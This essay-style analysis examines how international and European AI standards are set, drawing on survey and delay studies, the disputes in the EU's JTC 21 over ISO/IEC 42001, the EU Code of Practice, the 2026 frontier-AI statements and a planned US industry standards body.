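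In *Standards for global markets*, Büthe and Mattli (2010) report a 2001–2002 survey of standards managers and experts in five industries (chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, and iron and steel) in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. The survey received 1,385 responses, a response rate of 32 per cent.

Two theories failed to explain the difference. Krasner argued that powerful countries get the terms they want, which implies that American and European firms should have done about equally well, because the two sides were about equally powerful. The sociologists Loya and Boli thought engineers simply look for the best technical solution, which would also give neither side a regular advantage. This view still has supporters. In *Engineers as Visionaries?*, Büthe discusses Yates and Murphy's suggestion that private standard-setting follows "a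 very different logic from either commerce or politics".

Büthe and Mattli looked at how each country organises its own standard-setting, first in *Setting International Standards* (2003) and then more fully in *The New Global Rulers* (2011). ISO works through national bodies, so a firm does best if it hears about a project early and its country takes a single position. A European country usually has one main standards body, organised much like ISO. The United States has several hundred, including some 300 trade and industry associations. They compete with one another, earn money by selling their own standards, and share news of ISO projects only with their members.

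The survey results fit this explanation:

| | American firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Want standards developed internationally first and foremost** | 52% | 93% |
| **Know about a new standard by the public enquiry** | under 70% | 83% |
| **Often ask their national standards body for help** | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| **Often ask a government department for help** | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| **How often first drafts differ from the firm's practice (5 = very often)** | 2.42 | 2.06 |

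After allowing for exports, the cost of switching and several other differences, Büthe and Mattli found that American firms were 11.5 percentage points more likely than similar European firms to be rarely or never involved in international standards. Firm size made no difference, but they had also allowed for whether a firm's staff had already served on a committee. Large firms can more easily spare staff for committees, so this may hide part of the advantage of size.

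The results support Knight's view that firms want different standards and that some get their way more often, but they fit less well with his account of bargaining power. On that account, American firms should have been able to hold out for good terms, because their very large home market let them manage without an international standard better than most. Yet the first drafts were closer to European practice. Hearing about proposed standards early and agreeing on a position at home seem to have mattered more than having a good alternative to an international standard.

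The American firms that opposed the change were also rather like Gruber's reluctant joiners. They could not stop it, because starting a project at ISO is easy. Large developing countries such as India and Brazil were basing regulations on international standards, so an exporter had to follow them or give up those markets. But the survey recorded only firms' opinions of the change, so it doesn't show whether they earned less because of it.

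National organisation may not be the whole explanation either. ISO gives each country one vote, so the four European countries in the survey had four votes and the United States had one. European firms may also have been closer to meeting the new drafts because they already followed earlier ISO standards. The survey covered manufactured goods and was done long before SC 42 existed. *The Politics of International Standardization*, a later study with a new database on ISO, also finds that political, economic and strategic factors drive standardisation.

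### Commercial conflict and delay in internet standards

Disagreement over whose design to adopt can also slow a committee. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, measured this effect at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards that run the internet. Private companies supplied about half of its participants in 1993 and more than 80 per cent by 2001, and over the same period its standards took longer and longer to finish.

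Companies might have caused the delay by fighting for their own designs, but the technology was also becoming more complicated. To separate the two causes, Simcoe compared standards with the informational and experimental documents that the IETF also publishes. These documents go through the same process, often in the same working group, but the IETF does not endorse them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. Complicated technology or a slow working group chair should delay both kinds of document, while commercial conflict should delay only the standards.

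In simplified form, Simcoe estimated this equation:

*T* = *αI* + *βD* + *τDI* + other factors

*T* is the number of days a document took. *I* is 1 for a standard and 0 for any other document. *D* is the percentage of email domains on the working group's mailing list that belonged to the private sector. *β* measures the delay associated with commercial participation for all documents, and *τ* measures the extra delay for standards. If a rise in commercial participation slowed informational documents by 60 days and standards by 294, the estimated delay due to conflict would be the difference, 234 days.

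Simcoe's sample contained 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003. Those that became standards took 774 days on average, and those that became informational or experimental documents took 595. Simcoe estimated that each percentage-point increase in private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Participation grew by 30 points, which implies about eight extra months for a typical standard. The version published in the *American Economic Review* (Simcoe 2012) also links the slowdown to distributional conflict.

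Some of this delay could have been useful, because designs improve while a committee argues. In Simcoe's model, committees take too long only when firms both profit from having their own design chosen and cannot cheaply compensate the losers. A winner might compensate rivals by licensing its patents on generous terms.

Simcoe's method has some weaknesses. Authors could move a contested draft out of the standards track, which would understate the effect of conflict. To address this, Simcoe counted words such as "must" and "shall" in each first draft, because they indicate that the authors intended a standard. The share of company participants is also an indirect measure of conflict, since a group of one firm's staff would score high despite having little to disagree about. Drafts by academics and non-profit authors took three to six months longer. Simcoe suggests that these authors were less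 able or willing to make concessions, but they may also have had less time for revisions.

Simcoe's result is still strong evidence for Knight. Everyone at the IETF wanted computers to connect, as functionalists would expect, but the commercial value of each design slowed agreement. The study does not test Moe's theory, because it measures how long decisions took, not who won or whether anyone ended up worse off than before.

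### American and Chinese experts

In setting AI standards, governments compete with each other as well as firms. Von Ingersleben-Seip (2023), in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, found that American and Chinese technical experts readily worked together on technical AI standards in transnational standards bodies, but that governments were much less willing to cooperate on ethical standards in international organisations.

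Von Ingersleben-Seip offers three variables to explain the difference: the actors who belong to the organisation, the issues it deals with, and the games, in the game-theory sense, that the actors play there. For example, two developers who only need the same reporting format are playing a different game from two who could each profit by skipping a safety test.

The evidence is preliminary, as von Ingersleben‐Seip acknowledges, and the three variables are hard to separate because they change together. Technical experts were discussing technical issues, while governments were discussing ethical ones. Finding out which variable matters would require cases that mix them, such as experts discussing ethics. Roberts and Ziosi provide one such case. They find that the formal bodies struggle with fairness in language models, and since the participants are largely experts, the issue itself seems to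 cause some of the trouble.

In a master's thesis, *Geopolitics of AI Standardisation and its Impact on Fundamental Rights*, Tripathi (2025) similarly concludes that democratic coalitions have put language on fundamental rights into most new AI standards, while authoritarian-leaning proposals persist in areas involving surveillance. Tripathi relied on public documents and did not interview the delegates, so the thesis is better evidence of what countries proposed than of why they proposed it.

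The pattern of 2023 has therefore held only roughly. American and Chinese companies still join technical projects, including the foundation that looks after Anthropic's agent protocol, which Ant Group joined. Neither government has joined the main international statements on frontier AI of autumn 2026, but according to *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026), their officials were beginning discussions on AI safety in the week of 21 September, when President Xi Jinping was due at the White House.

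### China's strategy and the leadership of SC 42

Although ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat and Wael Diab chairs the committee, the editors it reappointed in October 2020 came from six countries, including China but not the United States. That list is six years old, and editors change as projects finish, so it is weak evidence of who edits or convenes today.

In December 2024, the United States Studies Centre reported that China had become the most active participant across ISO and the IEC as a whole. Over more than two decades, the number of leadership positions China held in technical committees had grown between five- and 17-fold, depending on the measure. The American share had levelled off or fallen.

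The Centre compared participation with measures of national innovation and concluded that China's rise mostly reflected its economic growth. European countries, not China, had more influence than their innovation would predict. The Centre found no clear sign that any country had captured the organisations, though it thought this could happen later. The figures cover every subject from shipping containers to screws, and a country can hold many posts without holding the ones that matter for AI.

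China's government tries to increase its influence in international standards bodies by using tax credits or subsidies to reward companies for the number of experts they send and proposals those experts submit. This probably produces more proposals, but a weak proposal earns the same reward as a strong one. China's 2021 national standards strategy aimed to bring 85 per cent of domestic standards into line with international ones. It is unclear whether China meant to adopt foreign standards or to persuade ISO to adopt Chinese ones, and the two would have nearly opposite effects on other countries.

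Büthe and Mattli's theory suggests another Chinese advantage. A single state agency, the Standards Administration of China, represents the country at both ISO and the IEC. It should be able to pass on information and settle on one position more easily than competing American bodies can. If so, China might gain influence even without subsidies, as European firms did.

Western governments want to shape standards too. Australia has said it wants international standards to reflect its values and innovations, and the American strategy of 2023 makes a similar point about values. The American and Chinese governments may both describe their aims as good engineering. As with companies, we can't distinguish a country's influence from its expertise by counting its committee chairs and experts.

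### Countries that adopt standards written by others

Many poorer countries play little part in these contests because they cannot afford to. Büthe and Mattli explain that a country needs specialists and someone to pay for their time and travel over several years. In January 2010, ISO had 105 full members and another 57, mostly developing or very small countries, that had limited rights and paid lower fees or none. Rich countries also ran the great majority of committees. These figures are old, but the costs remain. In 2024, the United States Studies Centre was still recommending that meetings offer online attendance and live translation.

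A country may benefit from a standard it did not help write. Suppose that writing its own AI standard would cost a country 4 and bring benefits of 6, for a net gain of 2. Adopting an international standard might cost 1 and bring benefits of only 5, because it suits local conditions slightly less well. Adopting it would then bring a net gain of 4, so functionalism explains why the country chooses it.

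But the choice is not entirely free, because a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement obliges members to base technical regulations that affect market access on international standards "whenever possible". If the international standard suits a country badly and brings benefits of only 2, adopting it yields a net gain of 1, compared with 2 from a standard of its own. A government that follows the rule is then worse off because of a text it had almost no chance to influence, which is close to the position of Moe's outsiders.

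The government did agree to join the WTO, presumably because it expected other benefits. The agreement also covers goods, so it matters more for a medical device that uses AI than for a language model that a foreign company offers online. Even a rich jurisdiction can find that a finished standard doesn't suit its needs, as the EU has with ISO/IEC 42001 and its AI Act, but it has the staff to write an alternative.

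Poorer countries have votes that larger powers want. Tripathi describes China lobbying developing countries to support its proposals at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, sometimes as part of wider technology deals. This resembles Moe's example of a rich country paying a poor one to accept its troops. Both governments may gain from the deal, but the people whose faces a surveillance system scans have no part in it.

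### The September 2026 statement

Many governments without leading AI companies of their own have begun to ask for common rules. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), as did the president of the European Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland published it on 21 September. A day later the number of countries had reached 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

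The statement makes three requests. Companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. United Nations members should consider creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model's capabilities cross an agreed threshold.

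Most of this fits a functionalist account, since the signatories face a common danger and lack information about it. But they are asking companies based mainly in other countries to bear much of the burden, and they cannot compel those companies to do so. The statement commits nobody to anything specific, which may help explain why so many governments agreed to it. As Fearon argues, parties have little reason to bargain hard over a deal that cannot be enforced.

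Companies did sign the later *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl published on 10 November. Its signatories are nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Britain, France and Japan joined this time, but the United States and China again did not. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by common technical standards.

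The wording on testing is weaker than in September. Developers will support independent evaluation where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The proposal for a new international institution is now only a plan to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". However, the signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.

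Knight's theory plausibly explains the weaker passages. A promise to test models achieves little unless the developers sign it, so they could have asked for concessions in return. But Britain, France or Japan might have asked for the same changes, and only the drafts could show who did.

### Would a US-led standard be go-it-alone power?

On the day the Finnish text appeared, OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which calls for global standards for frontier models and gives the US government the leading role. The plan gives particular attention to recursive self-improvement, by which OpenAI means AI systems taking on more of the work of developing their successors.

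*OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal to develop standards through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and national industry bodies. It would build on government institutes in ten other countries, not including China. The standards could cover how to measure automated research inside a company, when a human must review it, and how to report incidents. They would not be licences, and each government would decide whether to adopt them.

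On these terms the plan gives the United States influence but not go-it-alone power. A country that ignored the standard could carry on as before, at least until customers or trading partners began to require it. American developers would probably still have an advantage, because they would hear about drafts early and could help shape them, which is how European firms did well at ISO. OpenAI says the standards should not favour particular companies or countries, but it also wrote in *Keeping America out in front on AI* that American standards could become "a model for democracies around the world".

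An earlier proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further. As SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, Altman proposed in July a US-led forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". A country that already uses American models might then lose access by staying out. The following payoffs are invented:

| | United States | Country that uses American models |
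|---|---|---|
| **No forum** | 10 | 6 |
| **Forum exists, country stays outside** | 11 | 2 |
| **Forum exists, country joins** | 12 | 5 |

The country joins because 5 is better than 2, although it would have preferred to keep its 6. Gruber calls this go-it-alone power, and it depends on the United States being better off with the forum even if the country stays out.

It also depends on the country having no good alternative. If the country could get a nearly equivalent model from China, staying outside the forum might be worth 5.5, and it would stay out. The forum would still leave it 0.5 worse off, but it would not have to accept the forum's rules.

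The United States would have even less power over China itself. China has its own developers, so it would lose less if the United States withheld American models. If China didn't join a strict limit on self-improving AI, the limit would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, and the United States might be worse off than with no limit at all. China could therefore hold out for terms it liked, which is the kind of bargain Knight describes. The United States could more easily go ahead with just its allies on a common format for reporting incidents.

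Joining under pressure would not always leave a country worse off in the long run. If the forum prevented a serious accident, the country might do better than it would have without common rules, even if it never got back to 6. Countries outside the forum could benefit too, because a safer model reduces the risk to people everywhere.

OpenAI's September plan, as Constantin describes it, does not include Altman's condition on access. If Washington made access to American models depend on following the standard, a long list of members would no longer be good evidence that those members wanted the standard.

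## How Europe's AI standards and its code for general-purpose models were written

Under OpenAI's plan, each government would decide whether to adopt the standards. The European Union has already tied standards to its AI Act through the presumption of conformity, so the people who draft them largely decide what companies do to comply. The Act leaves the drafters plenty to decide. For example, it requires a provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to reduce the risks until what remains is "acceptable", but it gives no figure for the acceptable level.

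In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, took on the drafting. These standards affect a frontier developer mainly when someone builds its model into a high-risk system. The Act's rules for general-purpose models rely on a Code of Practice, which other people wrote by a different procedure.

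### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and under their code of conduct, participants must not reveal who else takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, therefore looked for members online for its January 2025 report, *Bias baked in*. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added people whom other users' posts described as members and a few from conference pages, for a total of 143 people.

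| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Corporations** | 54 | 38% |
| **Consultancies** | 24 | 17% |
| **Academia and think tanks** | 23 | 16% |
| **Civil society** | 13 | 9% |
| **Others** | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. But most European companies had only one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

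The Observatory acknowledges that the list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every name. It saw no reason to think that some kinds of members were more likely than others to mention the committee online. That seems optimistic, because consultants, unlike civil servants, can win clients by advertising this work.

The missing members could also change the result. The Commission told the Observatory that more than 200 experts had registered. If there were exactly 200, the Observatory missed 57. Corporations and consultancies would then make up from 39 per cent of the committee, if none of the 57 belonged to them, to 68 per cent, if all did. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, put the number of participants at over 1,000, which would make the sample an even smaller share of the total.

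The Commission has given two different answers about the balance of experts. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) accepted that industry had a majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026 the Commission instead cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

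The two counts may differ mostly because they classify consultants differently. If the Observatory had classed its 24 consultants as independents, corporations would have had 38 per cent of its list and everyone else 62 per cent. People who care about diversity may also have been more likely to answer the questionnaire, since the committee's task group on inclusiveness ran it. Outsiders cannot easily check either explanation, because the questionnaire's results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform.

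Neither count measures how much work each person does. An officer on one national AI committee told the Observatory that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Small companies have one important post through Small Business Standards, which represents them and convenes the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

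### One employer in several delegations

A company with offices in several European countries can join the national standards body in each. It pays a membership fee and places an employee on the national committee that follows JTC 21. Each committee agrees on a position, which its delegation takes to JTC 21's plenary meetings. The company's experts can also join the working groups that draft the text, where they speak for themselves and their employers.

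The United States Studies Centre described this advantage using a hypothetical American company, but people involved in AI standards told the Observatory that it happens. One had watched people from seven countries make much the same point in a meeting. It looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had seen an expert defend a comment by an expert from another country who worked for the same company.

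Some of the Observatory's sources also suspected that large companies pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where the companies have no office. This is hard to check because consultants do not have to say publicly whom they represent.

The Observatory found the same imbalance in the few national committees that publish their membership. Industry held more than half the places on the French and British committees, and 30 of the 52 on the Dutch one. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A delegation's leader must present the position agreed at home, but has some choice in how to do so. One expert said a leader can "abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object."

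A 2022 change to EU law may have made the national route more valuable. The Commission had complained that some multinationals held more votes in ETSI, the third European standards organisation, than the bodies that represent all interested parties. Under the new law, only delegates of national standards bodies may take decisions on standards that the Commission requests. This limits companies that vote in their own name. But a company that belongs to ten national bodies can still try to influence ten delegations, while a small German company can normally try to influence only Germany's.

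Much of this testimony is anonymous, and some comes from groups that compete with the companies for influence. But several people described the same practice, and Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, said openly that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit groups. The testimony shows that a company can make the same argument many times, but not that it wins.

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

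The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Large technology companies wanted JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, for this purpose, according to an expert who sat on both JTC 21 and SC 42. They stood to gain, since a company that already followed 42001 would have had little more to do. The Observatory also reports that a Microsoft employee had edited 42001 at SC 42 and was editing the same subject at JTC 21. A list of editors by country, like the one SC 42 approved in 2020, would not show such a link.

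Other experts objected that 42001 did not fit the Act. Hallensleben said it deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act deals with products. The Act also needs standards that contain requirements, because only requirements can support a presumption of conformity, but international AI standards tend to contain recommendations instead. The expert from both committees attributed this to lobbying by technology companies, since requirements cost them money.

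The most important disagreement was about the meaning of "risk". The Commission reads the word in ISO/IEC 42001 as risk to the organisation, whereas in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose a company finds that its hiring software underrates older applicants. Correcting the fault would cost €2 million. Leaving it would cost the company €500,000 in lawsuits and lost sales, and the applicants €5 million in wages. A manager who considers only the risk to the company would leave the fault alone and save €1.5 million. Having to consider the applicants as well would make their €5 million loss harder to dismiss. The Act makes the harm to applicants part of the decision, though it does not tell companies simply to compare these sums.

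JTC 21's members agreed to go through the subject line by line, following 42001 where it suited the Act and departing from it elsewhere. The Commission separately ruled 42001 unsuitable for the Act's requirement on quality management. According to the Observatory, the dispute delayed the start of work on the European standard by more than a year.

A functionalist can find support in this outcome. The companies had a reasonable argument that a business selling in 50 countries saves money by running one management system. The committee kept what was useful in the international text and changed what did not serve Europe's purpose. If company employees had controlled JTC 21, they could have adopted 42001 unchanged.

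However, the companies might have gained little by winning in the committee, because a standard gives a presumption of conformity only if the Commission accepts it. The result is therefore better evidence of the Commission's power than of the committee's independence.

Knight's theory explains the compromise well. Everyone needed a European standard, but they disagreed about which one. The companies still got a discussion that started from a text they preferred. This happened elsewhere too. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC standards. The Observatory could identify editors for seven of the international texts, and six of them represented companies.

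The dispute also reverses the pattern Büthe and Mattli found in manufacturing 20 years earlier, when American companies were the ones less keen on international standards. In AI, American companies hold important posts at the international level and have more reason to prefer international standards.

The choice of committee also affects who can take part. EU law gives four organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers, the right to join European committees but not to vote. They have no such right at ISO and the IEC, and Hennessy and Mügge report that some international committees have turned away three of the four. Moving a decision from JTC 21 to SC 42 could therefore exclude these groups without anyone having to defeat their arguments, which Moe would call agenda control.

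### What the Commission controls

The Commission has the most power at the beginning and end of the process. It tells the standards bodies what to cover in a written request, although it negotiates much of the content with them first. When the bodies deliver a standard, the Commission can deny it legal effect by not publishing its reference in the Official Journal. If a government or the European Parliament later objects, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

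During drafting, the Commission can watch and advise but cannot vote. CEN and CENELEC must report on their progress every six months. Seven Commission officials have registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission says its officials also advise the committee on what the law means. That advice can be quite influential in arguments about the meaning of "risk".

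The Commission also has influence through its funding. Hennessy and Mügge found that payments to ETSI from the Commission and the European Free Trade Association fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023, without a public explanation. The Commission also funds the four organisations with a right to take part. One of them, the European Trade Union Confederation, receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, including AI, which would pay for fewer than four specialists if each cost €100,000 a year.

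Hennessy and Mügge conclude that the EU has more control than its reputation as a laggard suggests, though using it could damage the legitimacy of European standard-setting. The EU gave CEN and CENELEC their official role and could take it away, but ISO and the IEC would carry on without European recognition. Part of their evidence comes from ten off-the-record interviews, which other researchers cannot check. One interviewee, a Commission policymaker, said that knowledge and good arguments win in standard-setting, not political pressure. In the dispute over 42001, the Commission had both a good argument and a veto, so we can't tell which persuaded the committee.

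A veto is also less useful to someone who needs an agreement. The Commission could reject a poor standard, but the law would then come into force without one. The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" instead. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but it was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

### The missed deadlines

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, the year before most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. By February 2026 it had not published a reference to any harmonised standard for the Act, and it told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay. CEN and CENELEC had already agreed to let JTC 21 skip the final vote on some standards.

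The Commission had already begun to change the law. On 19 November 2025 it presented a package intended to reduce the burden of digital rules on businesses, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The European Parliament adopted the part on AI in June 2026, and it became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) explains that systems with high-risk uses, such as hiring, now have until December 2027 to comply instead of August 2026. AI that serves as a safety component in other regulated products has until August 2028 instead of August 2027. Raposo thinks that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has only postponed the problem.

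The postponement most obviously benefited companies that sell high-risk systems. If complying costs a company €300,000 a year, a 16-month postponement saves it €400,000. Small companies may have needed the extra time most, because without a standard they would have had to work out for themselves what the law required. Companies that had prepared early lost some of their advantage over those that had not. The people these systems assess lost 16 months of protection, and most of them had no part in the decision.

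The delay may also have helped ISO/IEC 42001. Customers that wanted some assurance about an AI supplier could ask for a 42001 certificate while the European standard was unfinished. A certified company would still have to meet the Act's different requirements later.

### Did anyone want the delay?

Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies were slowing JTC 21 so that the work would stay at the international level. The companies had a possible motive, but the Observatory offers no document or first-hand account of such a plan.

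Knight's theory helps to show when a company would gain from delaying a standard. Suppose a strict European standard would cost the company 8. With no standard, complying with the law would cost it 10, but if legislators postponed the law, it would pay nothing for now. If the probability of postponement is *q*, having no standard costs the company 10(1 − *q*) on average.

| Probability of postponement | Average cost without a standard | Accept the strict standard at a cost of 8? |
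|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10 | Yes |
| **0.1** | 9 | Yes |
| **0.5** | 5 | No |

The company does better by holding out when *q* is above 0.2. If *q* is one half, it would accept only a standard that cost it less than 5. A possible postponement therefore raises its breakdown value and makes it a tougher negotiator, even if it never set out to delay the law.

The dates make it less likely that a company planned to postpone the law. The dispute over 42001 had already delayed the work by a year by January 2025, ten months before the Commission presented its package. A company that stalled in 2023 or 2024 to postpone the Act would have needed a good deal of foresight, more than one that stalled to keep the work at ISO.

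The delay also has more ordinary explanations. The Commission requested the standards more than a year before the Act became law, so JTC 21 began work before it knew exactly what the law would require, and the Commission had to replace the request in 2025. Nobody had written harmonised standards on fundamental rights before. Commercial conflict can also slow a committee without anyone intending it, as in Simcoe's study of internet standards. These causes could account for most of the delay, but they do not rule out deliberate stalling over 42001.

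The incentive is stronger now than in 2023. Legislators have shown that they will move the dates when the standards are not ready, so a company that dislikes a draft has more reason to think they might do so again.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Minutes of JTC 21's meetings might show who caused the delay, but the public cannot read them. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this secrecy to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Observatory wanted the Commission to disclose the experts' employers, ensure that consultants named their clients, and publish minutes and working documents. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September.

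The Commission replied that it did not have much of this information. The internal platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. This weakens the Commission's assurances about balance, because it cannot tell from its own records whether seven experts from seven countries all work for the same employer.

The Commission also argued that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only once its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the court ruling that gave the public access to finished standards does not cover drafts or minutes. It added that releasing them could harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The Commission's reading of the ruling is plausible, but it gives the public a right to see a standard only when it is too late to influence the text. People can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, though by then the committee has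 settled most of it.

The Observatory suggested copying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with its technical knowledge. That is a good argument against banning people with an interest, but a weaker one against making them declare it, since engineers can disclose who pays them and still contribute what they know.

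In an April 2026 letter, Anjinho wrote that important issues remained, particularly transparency and the Commission's legal means to improve it, and asked to meet Commission officials to discuss them (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

The decision came on 25 November 2026. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration. Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviewed their standards and was working to involve civil society more, but encouraged it to press the bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. The Ombudsman's office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance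 transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The decision therefore only partly supports the Observatory. Anjinho agreed that openness matters for rules that are key to carrying out EU law, but did not find that the Commission had failed in its duties. The suggestions also do not oblige CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, to publish anything.

Legislators could require participants to disclose their employers and clients. This would take little effort and would let outsiders see when one company was speaking through several delegations. The EU was already reviewing its 2012 regulation on standardisation, and a proposal to reform European standard-setting followed in October 2026.

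### The Code of Practice

The Act provides for a Code of Practice that developers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply until harmonised standards exist. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. The independent chairs and vice-chairs who led the work included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Nuria Oliver and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake.

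In JTC 21, company employees can draft a standard themselves, whereas independent chairs were responsible for the text of the code. But the developers had workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs that the other participants could not attend. The Observatory considered this arrangement at least as favourable to industry as the standards committee, and expected the developers to do most of the work.

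That prediction gives too little weight to the chairs' control of the draft, but private access can still be valuable to those who don't write it. A developer can explain in a workshop that a test is impractical, and a charity that is not there cannot answer. The workshops also have a good functional explanation: the chairs needed to know how developers test their models, and companies may not discuss this in front of competitors and critics. The chairs could have kept these discussions private and still let absent groups answer by publishing a summary of each request and their response to it.

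Drafts of the code differed on which systemic risks developers of the most capable models should assess. The first draft, of November 2024, included large-scale discrimination. The third, of March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks to consider. The final code, published on 10 July 2025, names four risks that these developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks.

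Developers had reason to welcome the change, because discrimination can occur in almost any use of a model. The chairs may also have had a technical reason for it. Whether a model discriminates depends heavily on how a company uses it, so the rules for high-risk systems may be better suited to the problem. But the EU has since postponed those rules, so job applicants must wait until December 2027 for the protection that was supposed to make the code's shorter list acceptable.

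The final code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Meta's refusal to sign the code shows that a large developer could decline, but Meta is still bound by the Act. Since August 2025, the Act has imposed duties on all providers of new general-purpose models, whether or not they sign. A developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies. As with a harmonised standard, most of the burden comes from the law, so Moe's theory fits the law better than the code.

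Refusing had few consequences in the first year because the Commission could not yet impose fines under these rules. It gained that power in August 2026, along with powers to demand information and evaluate models. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

Enforcement can make signing the code cheaper than refusing. Suppose that following the code costs a developer 5 a year more than its own approach, and that an investigation would cost it 40. Without enforcement, as before August 2026, the developer saves 5 a year by refusing. With enforcement, suppose the chance of an investigation each year is 5 per cent for a signatory and 25 per cent for anyone else. Signing then costs 7 a year on average (5 plus 5 per cent of 40) and refusing costs 10, so the developer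 would sign. A signature from 2025 may therefore mean that a developer found the code useful, wanted a good reputation, or expected enforcement to make refusal expensive later.

The Commission could also strengthen the code's legal position. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026), Anjinho opened another inquiry on 19 February 2026 into possible differences between the code and the Commission's guidelines on the Act. The complainant had suggested that the Commission adopt the code through an implementing act, a form of EU legislation, to give it "general validity" across the Union. Anjinho asked the Commission for its reasons for deciding whether to do so.

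That inquiry also covered how developers report their models' energy use. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) reports that Anjinho closed an inquiry on general-purpose models and energy consumption on 8 October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to meet the Act's aims for energy data. Developers would pay to collect the figures. Much of the benefit would go to people who share an electricity grid with a data centre, and they had no workshop of their own.

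## The self-regulatory authority planned by American AI companies

The European Commission can refuse to give a standard legal effect. The United States has no comparable federal law on frontier models, and President Donald Trump opposes passing one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore plan to set common safety rules through a private body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight. They first wanted a body that the government would supervise.

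### How the plan lost its government supervisor

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government regulate AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration supervises aviation, according to SiliconANGLE. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a more private arrangement in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He recommended a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms and is itself supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

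The body Hassabis proposes would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whether American or foreign, open or closed. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and signs of deception. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger seemed serious enough.

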